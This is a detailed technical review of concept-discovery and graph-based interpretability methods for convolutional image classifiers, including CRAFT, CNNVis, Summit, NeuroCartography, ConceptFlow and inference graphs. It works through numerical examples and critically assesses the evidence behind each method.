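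The risk in inference graphs may be smaller than the receptive fields suggest. *SIGN* reports that activation vectors in the top layers of convolutional networks are "highly local". Konforti and colleagues found that even in the uppermost layers of ResNet20, where the receptive field covers the whole input, the clusters stayed diverse and no single class dominated them. If the surroundings strongly affected every vector, vectors from the same kind of scene would probably resemble each other more.

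Removing the surroundings creates a different problem, because the network was not trained on cut-out shapes on a black background. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels can bias the analysis of a network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of their examples, in which a network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after the researchers masked parts of the image. The prediction seemed to depend more on the pattern of the mask than on the visible parts of the flatworm.

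The black background behind every region in a Connectome could affect the clustering, because the outline and the amount of black differ from region to region and the averaging step includes the black positions. An effect common to all regions would not change which ones cluster together, but two unrelated regions could end up in one concept because both are thin and diagonal. Enlarging the regions also distorts them, particularly for early layers. If a patch of gravel becomes five times as wide, a filter with a ten-pixel receptive field responds to the edge of one stone instead of the texture it covered in the original photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes of scale and shape.

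Image patches can still carry much of the information a network uses after they are cut out of their images. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted patches from a class's four most important concepts at random onto blank images. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly for 20 of 100 classes, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. Zebra stripes and basketball jerseys remain easy for the network to recognise in such collages, but concepts that depend on the arrangement of parts probably do not.

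A simple check would be to average the activation vectors inside each region on the intact photograph and cluster those averages as well. The mask may have produced any concept that appears only in the cut-out version, while a concept that appears only in the intact version probably depends on the surroundings.

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues enlarge random rectangular crops of the photographs instead of using masks. These crops are closer to what networks encounter, because developers often train networks on crops. But a rectangle around a wheel will usually include some road and some truck, and an algorithm that has to place each crop in a single cluster will handle such mixtures badly.

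### Additive parts instead of clusters

The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) divides methods for finding concepts into clustering and matrix factorization. CRAFT uses matrix factorization. It runs n image crops through the network up to one layer, averages each output over its spatial positions and stacks the results into a matrix A with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, with no negative entries, that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖². Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop.

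If a crop is half asphalt and half sky, averaging (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives (2, 2). This point is equally far from the wheel, asphalt and sky centres, so k-means would assign it to one of them arbitrarily. A factorization with the parts (4, 0) and (0, 4) correctly describes the crop as half of each. It also preserves the mixed vector from the grid, (4, 2), as one part asphalt and half a part sky.

But those two parts reproduce all sixteen vectors in the grid exactly, including the wheel at (4, 4), which becomes one part asphalt plus one part sky. The factorization doesn't need a separate wheel concept, so it might never produce one, whereas k-means with three clusters finds the wheels easily. Additive parts work well if the network represents a scene as a sum of features, but clusters can better represent a combination that has its own meaning.

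Allowing only non-negative numbers prevents parts from cancelling each other, which makes the result easier to interpret. It also requires that the layer's activations are never negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) keeps this requirement and notes that any network with ReLUs meets it. The solution is not guaranteed to be unique, although Fel and colleagues report little variation between runs.

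CRAFT selects images using the network's predictions, not the dataset's labels. Fel and colleagues argue that working only with correctly classified images can hide biases and failures. In their example, ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and CRAFT traced the error to concepts they call "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when shovelling snow.

### Searching earlier layers for sub-concepts

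Late layers tend to merge different features of a class, because the network only has to separate one class from another, so a concept found there may be a mixture that no one can name. When this happens, Fel and colleagues take the 10 per cent of crops with the largest amount of that concept and factorize those crops' activations again at an earlier layer. This yields sub-concepts, and repeating the step gives a hierarchy.

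The Connectome narrows its search within each photograph, whereas CRAFT selects crops and allows a sub-concept to appear anywhere in them, including in the background around the object. The Connectome's nesting makes it clearer which part of the image each early concept belongs to, but CRAFT does not depend on one segmentation being right.

Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, who had to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept. When sub-concepts replaced the original concepts, accuracy rose from 70 to 75 per cent among the experts, which could be chance (p = 0.18), and from 61 to 67 per cent among the others (p = 0.043). In a separate test, participants saw a crop and chose whether the concept or its sub-concept suited it better. Both groups preferred the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. But a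 smaller and more uniform group will often look like a better match, so this preference does not show that the network uses the sub-concept.

Another experiment measured how well people could predict a network's decisions on new images after seeing explanations from CRAFT or ACE. A score of 1 means they did as well as people who saw no explanations. When participants saw only the concepts, without heatmaps, CRAFT scored 1.38 and ACE 1.15 on telling huskies from wolves, and 1.12 and 1.05 on classifying leaves. On telling two species of fox apart, both methods made people worse, with scores of 0.88 and 0.78. CRAFT did better each time, but the methods differ in how they cut up the images, group the activity and rank the concepts, so we can't tell from the scores how much the additive parts contributed.

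## Grouping neurons, channels and object parts

Inference graphs and the Connectome both cluster locations within photographs. Other methods make nodes from the network's units or from patterns within a filter. In this literature, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, so a wheel neuron is a channel that is active wherever there is a wheel.

### CNNVis: neurons with similar class averages

Liu and colleagues assume that neurons with similar activity have similar roles. Comparing neurons on every training image would take too long, so they average each neuron's activity by class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, each neuron has ten averages. The user then groups neurons with similar averages by k-means or by mean shift, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

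Class averages do not show which image feature activated a neuron. Suppose one neuron responds to wheels and another to windscreens. Both might average 3 on cars, 3 on trucks and 0 on the other eight classes, so they would be grouped together. Even on CIFAR-10, an expert found a neuron for colour patches in a cluster made up mainly of stripe detectors. He used CNNVis to drag it to a better cluster, but a graph edited this way partly reflects the expert's judgement.

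The edges come from the network's learned weights. If the weights connecting two clusters are 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.7, their average is zero, which would make the clusters look unconnected. Liu and colleagues therefore average the positive and negative weights separately, which gives 0.5 and −0.5. This still leaves far too many edges to draw, so CNNVis finds sets of earlier clusters that all have similarly strong links to the same later clusters and draws each set's edges as one bundle. It hides the weak edges unless the user asks for them.

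These weights are the same for every photograph. A weight of 0.5 contributes nothing when the earlier neuron outputs zero, so a strong edge in CNNVis shows that the network can pass on a signal, but not whether it does so for a given class.

The weights were useful for finding faults. Training stalled after one expert changed the loss function of a network with ten convolutional layers. In CNNVis, he saw that most of the weights were negative and that the share of neurons with zero activity grew from layer to layer. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so mostly negative weights produce mostly negative sums, which the next ReLU turns into zeros. A neuron that outputs zero gets no weight updates, and the network stops learning. The expert added batch normalization, which rescales the values before each ReLU, and the error fell to 9.43 per cent, compared with about 11.3 per cent for the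 original network.

A version with 20 convolutional layers and an error of 14.77 per cent showed the opposite pattern. In several consecutive layers, almost all the weights were positive, so the sums were mostly positive too. The ReLUs left these sums unchanged, and the layers together did little more than a single linear step could.

Both diagnoses rely on the signs of weights and on silent neurons, so they support CNNVis more as a debugging tool than as an account of how features combine. Another comparison relied more on the clusters. A network a quarter as wide as the original had an error of 17.39 per cent, and its last convolutional layer contained clusters that mixed classes, including one whose example images were three trucks and a car. Three of the paper's co-authors were among the six experts who helped design the system, so the case studies don't show how well it would work for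 outsiders.

### Summit: counting channels and influences

*Summit* covers 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and nine layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier whose modules each run several convolutions in parallel. For each photograph, the system records only the most active channels in each layer. It then counts how many of the roughly 1,200 photographs in each class had a given channel on that list. Each appearance adds one to the channel's count, however strongly the channel responded.

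Counting prevents a few extreme photographs from dominating the result, but a channel that is highly active on almost every photograph will have a high count in every class. Konforti and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing a visual word's frequency by its overall frequency, and the same correction would be easy to apply to channel counts.

*Summit* computes its edges from an intermediate step of convolution. A filter has a separate window of weights for each channel of the previous layer, so it produces one map per earlier channel and then adds the maps. Before the addition, each earlier channel's contribution can be measured separately. If a wheel channel contributes 5 to a later channel, an asphalt channel 3 and a sky channel 0.2, the top two contributors are wheel and asphalt. *Summit* counts how often each earlier channel is among the top contributors across the photographs of a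 class. These edges depend on both the weights and the activity, so a channel that is inactive throughout a class cannot get a strong edge from its weights alone.

The resulting graph for tench, a species of fish, contains a channel that the researchers call "hands holding fish". Channels for scales, a person and fish feed into it. InceptionV1 classifies tench accurately, and the graph suggests that it does so partly by recognising the people who hold them. Testing the network on images of tench in a river, where it might do worse, would be a simple way to check the graph.

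### NeuroCartography: neurons active in the same places

Networks often have several channels for the same feature, such as a dog's nose, and a graph of single channels shows each one separately. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) merges such channels in two stages by comparing where they are active.

In the first stage, the researchers list the 200 ImageNet photographs that most activate each neuron in InceptionV1. The similarity s of two neurons is the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two neurons share 50 photographs, s is 50/350, or about 0.14.

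Comparing every pair of neurons would be slow, so *NeuroCartography* uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts items into buckets that similar items probably share. It runs b rounds with r random codes each, and two neurons share a bucket if all r codes match in at least one round. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b, where s is the probability that a single code matches. With r = 3 and b = 2,000, two neurons that have 50 photographs in common share a bucket 99.7 per cent of the time, and two that have 20 in common do so about 25 per cent of the time. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square.

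This first stage can put car neurons and road neurons in one group, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second stage separates them by position. For each pair of neurons, it divides the number of grid positions where both are active by the number where at least one is, using up to 100 sampled photographs per group. CNNVis might merge a wheel neuron and a windscreen neuron, but they have little overlap by this measure.

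Here the hashing is much stricter, with r = 15 and b = 20. An overlap of 0.9 on a photograph gives a 99 per cent chance of a match, and an overlap of 0.7 gives about 9 per cent. However, two neurons need to match on only one of the sampled photographs. If their overlap were 0.7 on each of 100 photographs, and the chances were independent, they would almost certainly match at least once. The method therefore merges neurons more readily than the single-photograph figure suggests. It also counts any activity above zero as high, so a faint response can contribute as much overlap as a strong one.

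A separate procedure records which neurons tend to be active together. It gives each neuron a vector, pulls together the vectors of neurons that share top photographs, and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. Neurons for dog faces and dog tails end up close together, although they aren't in the same cluster.

The interface displays the two results side by side. The Neuron Projection View is a flat map of these vectors, and clicking a neuron there adds it to a Neuron Neighbor View. The Graph View shows the neuron clusters that matter for one class, arranged by layer and linked. A feature called Concept Cascade lets a user activate one cluster and follow the clusters it triggers in later layers. While exploring the Maltese dog class, Park and colleagues went from a "dog face" cluster to a "furry dog face" cluster in a later layer. They chose these names by hand.

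Park and colleagues also used Concept Cascade to find a group of curve detectors that other researchers had previously identified manually. This match is better evidence than a plausible-looking path, since the earlier work did not depend on Concept Cascade. Park and colleagues report that participants in a large human evaluation found the groups coherent.

*NeuroCartography* acknowledges that its method cannot divide a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the method can only place the whole neuron in a group. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) instead starts from single neurons and links them into several small circuits for a given query, based on how they depend on each other and how well their meanings match.

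### A tree of filters for one class

None of these groupings orders the filters within a layer. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, tries to order them with a "prediction tree" for one class and one layer. Each leaf is the layer's output for one image. The algorithm finds the two most similar outputs, replaces them with their average, and repeats this until it has built a tree.

For each merge, the algorithm also identifies a "critical filter", the one that contributes most to the similarity between the two outputs. Suppose a layer has three filters, whose activity is (4, 1, 0) on one horse photograph and (4, 0, 1) on another. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is about 0.94. Removing the first filter lowers it to 0, while removing either of the others raises it to 0.97, so the first filter is critical. The algorithm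 then removes that filter from consideration and continues with the next merge.

In Dai's horse example, filters near the root respond to the head or torso, those further down to the mane and neck, and those near the leaves to the direction in which the horse stands. This order comes from the clustering algorithm and not from the network, because all the filters in a layer work at the same time, although Dai describes it as a decision path that starts with the head or torso. The tree is a grouping of horse photographs, with a filter attached to each group. Dai also cautions that the tree gives only an approximate order of the filters' contributions and that filters may respond to things that people would not call features.

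### Explanatory graphs: several patterns in one filter

*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* describes how to separate the patterns in one filter, such as a horse's head and neck, without needing part labels. The method relies on parts of an animal keeping roughly the same arrangement. If a peak in a filter's activity always appears just above a pattern found in a later layer, it probably marks a real part. A peak that turns up in unrelated places is more likely to be background.

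The researchers fit the graph from the top layer downwards:

1. At the last selected layer, give each filter a fixed number of patterns, each with a typical position in the image, and fit these positions to the filter's activity.
2. At the layer below, start the patterns at random positions.
3. In each training image, use the patterns already located in the layer above to predict where each lower pattern should be.
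4. Adjust the typical positions to fit the activity better, and link each pattern to the 15 patterns above that best predict its location. Do this for 20 rounds.
5. Move down to the next selected layer and repeat from step 2.

Step 3 predicts a pattern's position from the positions of the patterns linked to it. Suppose a head pattern typically sits at (60, 50), counting pixels from the top left, and an ear pattern at (65, 30), which is 5 pixels to the right of the head and 20 pixels above it. If the head appears at (90, 70) in a new photograph, the ear should be near (95, 50). The method makes such a prediction from each linked pattern, with a Gaussian spread around it, and combines the predictions. If the prediction from a neck pattern is (99, 54) with the same spread, the combined prediction is centred on (97, 52). A peak at (96, 51) fits well. A peak of the same filter at (30, 120) belongs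 to another pattern or to an extra component reserved for noise.

Each filter has a mixture model like the one behind visual words, but it describes the positions of activity instead of activation vectors. An edge therefore records that two patterns appear together and how far apart they usually are. An inference graph does not keep this spatial information, so it would treat an ear above a head the same as an ear below it.

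The fitting procedure does not use the weights between layers, so an edge, like a co-occurrence count, can link patterns that the network does not combine. The graph also has no class node, so it does not show how much any part matters to a prediction.

The graphs are large. For VGG-16, the researchers used layers 9, 10, 12 and 13, each of which has 512 filters. With 40 patterns per filter in the first two layers and 20 in the other two, the graph has 61,440 nodes. Their figure shows 1 per cent of the nodes and 10 per cent of those nodes' edges.

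Before explaining the network, they also trained it further to distinguish one kind of animal from background, using photographs cropped to the animal. Cropping probably matters for the top layer, where the method relies on each pattern appearing near a fixed position in the image. A graph for a thousand-class network with uncropped photographs might be much less tidy.

### How stable and transferable the part patterns are

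To check that a node follows one part, the researchers measured the distance from its location to marked points on a bird's head, back and tail. They then calculated how much each distance varied between photographs, as a fraction of the image diagonal. For VGG-16, the average variation was 0.064 for graph nodes and 0.140 for whole filters, or about 20 and 44 pixels in a 224-pixel image. For ResNet-50, the values were 0.085 and 0.133. The improvement is large, but the fitting procedure searches for patterns with stable positions, and this test measures that same stability.

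A stronger test is whether the nodes help with a task they were not fitted to. The researchers marked three animal heads per category and kept the graph nodes that appeared near them. Together, these nodes predicted the position of the head in new photographs. The table gives the normalised distance between the predicted and true positions (lower is better).

| Dataset | Explanatory graph | Same kind of model, patterns found with part labels | Best other method |
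|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| VOC Part (6 animals) | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.244 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part (30 animals) | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.184 |

The graph did better on average than every other method, but not for every animal. On cows in VOC Part, for example, a rival method did better, scoring 0.220 to the graph's 0.258. The most informative comparison is with the earlier system in the middle column, which combines patterns in the same way but used part labels to find them. Its results are almost as good, so much of the advantage over the other methods may come from their shared way of combining patterns and not from the explanatory graph. Still, the patterns found without part labels are at least as good as those found with them.

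The absolute accuracy is lower than these distances might suggest. On the 30 animals, the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half in 39.1 per cent of cases, compared with 31.9 per cent for the best alternative. Some of the misses occur because the system finds the centre of a part but doesn't model its size carefully. The researchers call the graph a rough representation of the network's knowledge and report that textures remain hard to separate. The transfer results make it likely that the nodes are useful part detectors, but don't test whether the network relies on those parts to recognise the animal.

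### ConceptFlow: filters and a fixed list of concepts

ConceptFlow, by Mu and colleagues, starts from a list of named concepts arranged in levels. For handwritten digits, the levels run from strokes through shapes such as corners to the digits themselves.

To describe a filter, one method creates an image of the patterns the filter has learned and lays it over an input image. The network processes the combined image, and an attention module compares the output with every concept on a list. The module gives each concept a share of its attention, and the shares add up to one. Repeating this for many inputs shows how each concept's share varies for that filter.

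Mu and colleagues link concepts in adjacent layers if their shares follow similar trends, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. Suppose five images have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for "cornered shape" at one filter and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 for "digit 7" at a filter in the next layer. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. They ignore the sign of ρ, so two concepts with exactly opposite trends get as strong a link as two with the same trend.

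A concept transition matrix turns the correlations into proportions. If a concept correlates at 0.9 with one later concept and at 0.3 with another, the matrix gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Correlations of 0.3 and 0.1 would produce the same numbers, so the matrix shows the relative strength of a concept's links but not their absolute strength. Each pair of filters in adjacent layers has its own matrix, and even the three-layer digit network, with 64, 64 and 128 filters, has 12,288 pairs. The researchers use k-means to reduce these to a few typical matrices, one of which links "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape".

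A more basic problem is that the attention module uses the network's final output. A first-layer filter covers only 3 × 3 pixels, but it can receive attention for "digit 7" because the image laid over the input has passed through all the later layers. Two filters may also have correlated concepts only because the researchers tested both on the same images.

### ConceptFlow's pruning test

The best evidence for the links comes from removing connections. Mu and colleagues set the weight between two filters to zero if the filters had a strong conceptual link. The digit network, which sorts digits into odd and even, started at 99.6 per cent accuracy. Removing the first few connections had little effect, which the researchers attribute to backup routes. With about 30 per cent removed, accuracy fell to around 50 per cent, or chance. When they removed only connections between filters without such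 links, accuracy was still around 60 per cent with nearly 95 per cent of those connections gone. The linked filters clearly matter more, but they may also be the most active ones. Comparing them with equally active but unlinked filters would show whether activity explains the difference.

The second network sorts ten kinds of animal into carnivores and herbivores with 83.9 per cent accuracy. Removing linked connections reduced accuracy to 40 per cent, while other kinds of pruning reduced it to about 60. Mu and colleagues take the lower figure, which is worse than guessing, as a sign that they had disrupted essential semantic structures. However, these numbers are weak evidence that the links carry meaning, because 60 per cent of the images belong to one class and 40 per cent to the other. A broken network that always gives the same answer will score 60 or 40 per cent, depending on the answer.

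With a fixed list, "tail" has the same definition throughout the network. But someone has to write the list and label the images, which Mu and colleagues did by hand for both datasets. The attention module also has to be trained together with the network, so ConceptFlow can't simply explain an existing classifier.

Gaps in the list are hard to notice. A filter's shares must add up to one, so a filter that detects water would still have its shares spread across the animal concepts if water were missing from the list. For seals, ConceptFlow gave high relevance to "quadrupedal". Mu and colleagues suggest that a seal's limbs and posture resemble those of four-legged animals, but "quadrupedal" could equally be the closest available word for something the list lacks.

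### One channel that responds to two patterns

A group of channels is easy to switch off by setting them to zero, but the meaning of the result is less certain, as a small example with cat faces and car fronts shows. The numbers are each channel's activity on the two patterns.

| Channel | Cat face | Car front |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

If these are also the average activities for the classes "cat" and "car", a method like CNNVis would compare the rows. A is about 4.1 from B and about 6.1 from C, so the method would group A and B into a "cat face" cluster and leave C as "car front".

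Suppose the network's score for "car" is A + C, which is 9 on a photograph of a car. Switching off the "cat face" cluster lowers the score to 5, so someone who trusted the labels might conclude that the network uses cat faces to recognise cars. Switching off the "car front" cluster lowers the score only to 4, because A still responds to the car, so this test would underestimate how much car fronts matter.

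Clustering activation vectors compares the columns instead. A cat face produces (6, 5, 0) and a car front (4, 0, 5), which are 7.3 apart and easy to separate, and channel A can contribute to both. But no single channel can be switched off to remove "car front", so a researcher would have to change the vectors at the positions where it appears. Setting them to zero would also erase anything else the network had detected there, and could produce activity unlike any in training.

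*Summit* could show channel A in both class graphs, where readers could infer its role in each from its neighbours. That doesn't help with a filter that responds to two parts of the same animal, such as a horse's head and neck. An explanatory graph can separate those parts if they keep a regular arrangement.

Before switching off a group of channels, it is worth checking how each one responds to images of other classes. In the example, channel A's activity of 4 on cars would show that the "cat face" label is incomplete.

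## Linking clusters by how often they occur together

A convolutional network learns weights between its filters, but not between clusters of activation vectors. Konforti and colleagues instead link clusters, which they call words, by counting how often the clusters occur together. Their inference graph has a strong edge between two words if the lower-layer word appears inside the higher-layer word's receptive field more often than it does in general.

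### From counts to probabilities

In two neighbouring layers of the graph, every position of every photograph already belongs to one visual word. A slot pairs a position in the higher layer with a lower-layer position in its receptive field. N(s, t) is the number of slots, over all validation images, in which the higher position belongs to word s and the lower position belongs to word t.

In the 4 × 4 grid from the earlier example, sky and asphalt each filled six positions and wheel filled four. A 3 × 3 window fits into that grid in four places, so the next layer has 2 × 2 positions with nine slots each. Suppose its upper two positions belong to the word "wheel against the sky" and its lower two to "wheel on the road". This gives the following counts.

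| Higher word | Wheel | Asphalt | Sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel against the sky | 8 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Wheel on the road | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |

Dividing a count by its row total gives P(t | s), the probability of finding word t at a random place in the receptive field of s. For asphalt beneath "wheel on the road", this is 8/18, or about 0.44. The method also uses P(t), the share of positions in the lower layer that t fills across all the images.

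### Deriving the score

The edge is meant to answer the question of which lower words make s more likely. Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that can be estimated by counting:

P(s | words in the field) = P(words in the field | s) × P(s) / P(words in the field).

Nobody could count whole arrangements of words, however. With 450 lower words and a receptive field of 10 × 10 positions, there are 450^100 possible arrangements, and almost none of them would ever occur twice. Konforti and colleagues therefore assume that the positions in the field are independent of each other, both in general and when the higher word is known. Each of the two long probabilities then becomes a product with one factor per position. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

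log P(s | words in the field) ≈ log P(s) + Σ_q log [P(t_q | s) / P(t_q)],

where t_q is the word at position q. All positions with the same word contribute the same amount, so they can be grouped. If word t fills Q(s, t) slots, its total contribution is

score(s, t) = Q(s, t) × log [P(t | s) / P(t)].

The term log P(s) is the same for every lower word, so it does not affect the ranking. The score's two factors are how often the lower word occurs in the receptive field and how much more likely it is to occur there than elsewhere.

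### A worked example

Suppose a higher word occurs ten times and has nine slots each time, making 90 slots in all. Three lower words fill them. Word A might be grey road surface, B a spoked wheel and C foliage.

| Lower word | Slots filled | Share of slots | Overall rate | Log ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.223 | 10.0 |
| B | 18 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.303 | 41.4 |
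| C | 27 | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.659 | −17.8 |

A fills half the slots, but it is common everywhere, so its presence is weak evidence for the higher word. B fills a fifth of them but ranks first because it is ten times as frequent here as in general. C fills more slots than B but has a negative score because foliage is rarer beneath this word than elsewhere.

The log ratio alone would rank rare words too highly. A word that filled a single slot and had an overall rate of 0.0005 would have a log ratio of 3.1, higher than B's. Multiplying by its count of 1 gives it a score of only 3.1.

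A ratio also becomes unusable if a new photograph contains a pair of words that never occurred together in the validation images, because P(t | s) is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Konforti and colleagues avoid this problem because they explain images from the validation set. For other photographs, adding a small number to every count beforehand prevents it.

### Selecting nodes from the class downwards

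Once every pair of words has a score, the selection algorithm can work backwards from the prediction. The user chooses Z, the number of words to keep in each layer.

1. Gather the images to be explained, all of which the network assigns to the same class. That class is the first node.
2. In the next modelled layer down, give every word a total by adding up its scores for all the nodes already selected in the layer above.
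3. Keep the Z words with the highest totals, and use their individual scores as the weights of the edges.
4. Treat these Z words as the ones to be explained, and repeat from step 2 until the lowest modelled layer.

At the first step down, the receptive field is the whole grid, because the fully connected layers use every position. With a 14 × 14 grid and 50 images, the class node has 9,800 slots.

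This method requires little computation. For the four VGG-16 dictionaries, keeping three words per layer takes 3,750 scores, even though the layers contain 13.5 billion possible paths with one word per layer.

In the published graphs, Konforti and colleagues draw an arrow only if the log ratio is positive. They colour it green if the log ratio is above 1, which with natural logarithms means that the lower word is at least 2.7 times as frequent as usual. The number on the left of each arrow is the lower word's frequency in the receptive field, and the number on the right is the log ratio. In the example, A would get an ordinary arrow, B a green one and C none. C would still appear as a node if Z were 3, because the algorithm always keeps Z words.

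### One procedure for a class or an image

A class graph and an image graph differ only in the counts Q, which come from the images being explained. The probabilities in the log ratio come from the full set of validation images in both cases.

Suppose the higher word from the example occurs once in a photograph, where A fills eight of its nine slots, C fills one and B fills none. A then scores 8 × 0.223 = 1.8, C scores −0.7 and B scores 0. The road surface would therefore rank first in the graph for this photograph, although the spoked wheel would rank first in the class graph.

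So an image graph applies typical links to one image. Its nodes depend on what the photograph contains, but the log ratios on its arrows aren't specific to that photograph. If the network combined two features in an unusual way on a single image, the graph probably wouldn't show it.

Scores also grow with the number of images. B's score of 41.4 comes from ten occurrences of the higher word, and a thousand occurrences with the same proportions would give about 4,140. The log ratios and the shares of slots are better for comparing a class graph with an image graph.

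In *GMM CNN*, the script for class graphs requires a class name. For the image graph script, the user must specify how many graphs to draw and whether to use photographs that the network classified correctly or wrongly.

### What layer-by-layer selection can miss

Within one layer, keeping the Z highest totals is the best choice under the method's assumptions, because the words' contributions are additive. The method is weaker across layers, because once the algorithm drops a word, it never considers what feeds into that word.

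Suppose three words in the top layer score 40, 38 and 37, and Z is 2, so the algorithm drops the third word although it is almost as important as the others. In the layer below, word X scores 5 for each of the two kept words and 60 for the dropped one, while word Y scores 8 and 6 for the kept words and 0 for the dropped one. Y therefore ranks above X, with a total of 14 against 10. If the algorithm had kept all three top words, X would have ranked above Y, with 70 against 14.

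Adding up the scores can also hide a strong link. A word that scores 30 for one selected node and −25 for another has a total of 5, so it may well be left out of the graph. This could easily happen with stripes. One zebra graph in Konforti and colleagues' supplement has three words in the same layer for vertical, right-leaning and left-leaning stripes. A word in a lower layer for edges of one orientation might support one of these words and count against the other two.

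Frequent words influence the totals more than rare ones. If a selected word has 9,000 slots, a lower word that fills a tenth of them, at 1.5 times its usual rate, scores about 365. If another selected word has 180 slots, a lower word that fills half of them, at ten times its usual rate, scores only 207, although it describes its target far better. The lower part of the graph may therefore mostly explain whichever higher word covers the largest area.

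The algorithm doesn't check for duplicates either. It scores each word separately, so several versions of the same background can fill a layer. In the graph for the tractor that VGG-16 mistook for a snowplow, all three words in the top layer combine a pale background with something else. This may accurately reflect the network, but a larger Z would show whether any different words scored just below them.

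A reader can test for most of these problems by raising Z from three to, say, six and checking whether the lower layers change. If they do, the smaller graph left out something important to its structure.

### Fully connected networks and the Viterbi path

Fully connected networks allow a more complete solution because they have no grid, so each layer produces one activation vector per image. Konforti and colleagues assign each vector to one cluster, so an image passing through five layers becomes a sequence of five clusters.

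A hidden Markov model describes these sequences. It has a hidden state that changes from step to step, and each state depends only on the one before it. Here the steps are layers, the states are clusters, and each cluster produces the activation vectors observed in its layer. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each cluster to each cluster in the next layer.

The clusters and the transitions are trained together. For each training image, the forward-backward algorithm computes the probability of every pair of consecutive clusters, given the activity in all the layers. The training procedure keeps running averages of these probabilities. Dividing the average for the pair (k′, k) by the total for all pairs that start with k′ gives the transition probability from k′ to k. In the convolutional version, the clusters are fixed before the links are counted.

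The most probable sequence of clusters for an image is called its Viterbi path, after the algorithm that finds it. Suppose the activity in one layer fits a "car" cluster with a weight of 0.6 and a "truck" cluster with a weight of 0.4, and the activity in the next layer fits both equally well. Images in the car cluster move to car or truck with a probability of 0.5 each, while images in the truck cluster stay in truck with a probability of 0.9. The two paths that start with car each have a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The path from truck to truck has a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so it is the Viterbi path, even though car had the higher weight in the first layer.

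The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying every one. For each cluster in a layer, it keeps only the best path leading there, since a worse one could never be part of the best overall path. Konforti and colleagues used 40 clusters in each of the five hidden layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10. This allows about 102 million sequences, but the algorithm considers only 6,400 transitions between clusters. The researchers used such paths to find the layer at which a misclassified image diverges from the path of its true class.

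In their slides, Konforti and colleagues give the average share of each cluster's examples that belong to its most common class. In the fully connected network, this share was 34 per cent in the first layer, 39 in the second, 67 in the third, 99 in the fourth and 100 in the fifth. By the fourth layer, naming the cluster is almost the same as naming the class, which suggests that the more interesting transitions in a path come earlier. In five blocks of ResNet20, trained on the same ten classes, the share stayed between 11 and 17 per cent.

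That difference also shows why one path per image would describe a convolutional network poorly. The network's words are spread over different parts of the image, and its prediction depends on many of them at once. A hidden Markov model would need a separate hidden state for every position, linked to all the positions in its receptive field, and computing exact probabilities for such a model is not feasible. The independence assumptions make that computation unnecessary.

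### Neighbouring positions are not independent

The assumption that positions are independent is clearly false, because if one position shows sky, the next one probably does too. Research on dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, found the same kind of correlation. *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks* (2014) reports that ordinary dropout on convolutional feature maps generally lengthened training without preventing overfitting, because neighbouring activations are strongly correlated. *DropBlock* (2018) explains that information about the input can still reach the next layer when single units are dropped, so it removes whole blocks of neighbouring positions instead.

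These papers are about single activations rather than visual words, but the effect also applies to the score, which counts nine adjacent sky positions as nine separate pieces of evidence when they may be worth little more than one.

In the worked example, the three scores add up to 33.7, or 3.37 for each of the ten occurrences. If the higher word fills 1 per cent of its layer, the formula gives it an average probability of about 0.01 × e^3.37 ≈ 0.29, which looks reasonable. But with the same proportions in a receptive field of 10 × 10 positions, the sum is 37.4 per occurrence, and the formula gives about 180 trillion, far above the maximum probability of 1.

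The method uses the scores only to rank words, so an absurdly high total would do no harm if every score were inflated by the same factor. But large uniform areas contain more repetition than small parts, so their scores are inflated more. Suppose a background word fills 60 slots with a log ratio of 0.5, and a hub-cap word fills 10 slots with a log ratio of 2. The background word ranks higher, with a score of 30 against 20. If its 60 slots are worth only 20 independent ones, its score should be 10, and it should rank below the hub-cap word.

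Dividing all counts by a constant wouldn't fix this. *DropCluster* (2020) reports that the shapes of correlated regions tend to vary between channels, and they probably vary between visual words too. A simple alternative is to count a word once per receptive field, however many slots it fills there, and to compute its overall rate the same way. Background words that fall sharply in the new ranking had ranked high because of the area they cover.

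Overlapping receptive fields add to the problem. With 3 × 3 windows, a lower position in the middle of a large grid lies in nine receptive fields, so the method counts it nine times, while it counts positions near the border fewer times. In the 4 × 4 grid, the four central positions are in all four receptive fields, while each corner is in only one. The central positions are all wheel, so wheel fills 25 per cent of the grid but 44 per cent of the slots.

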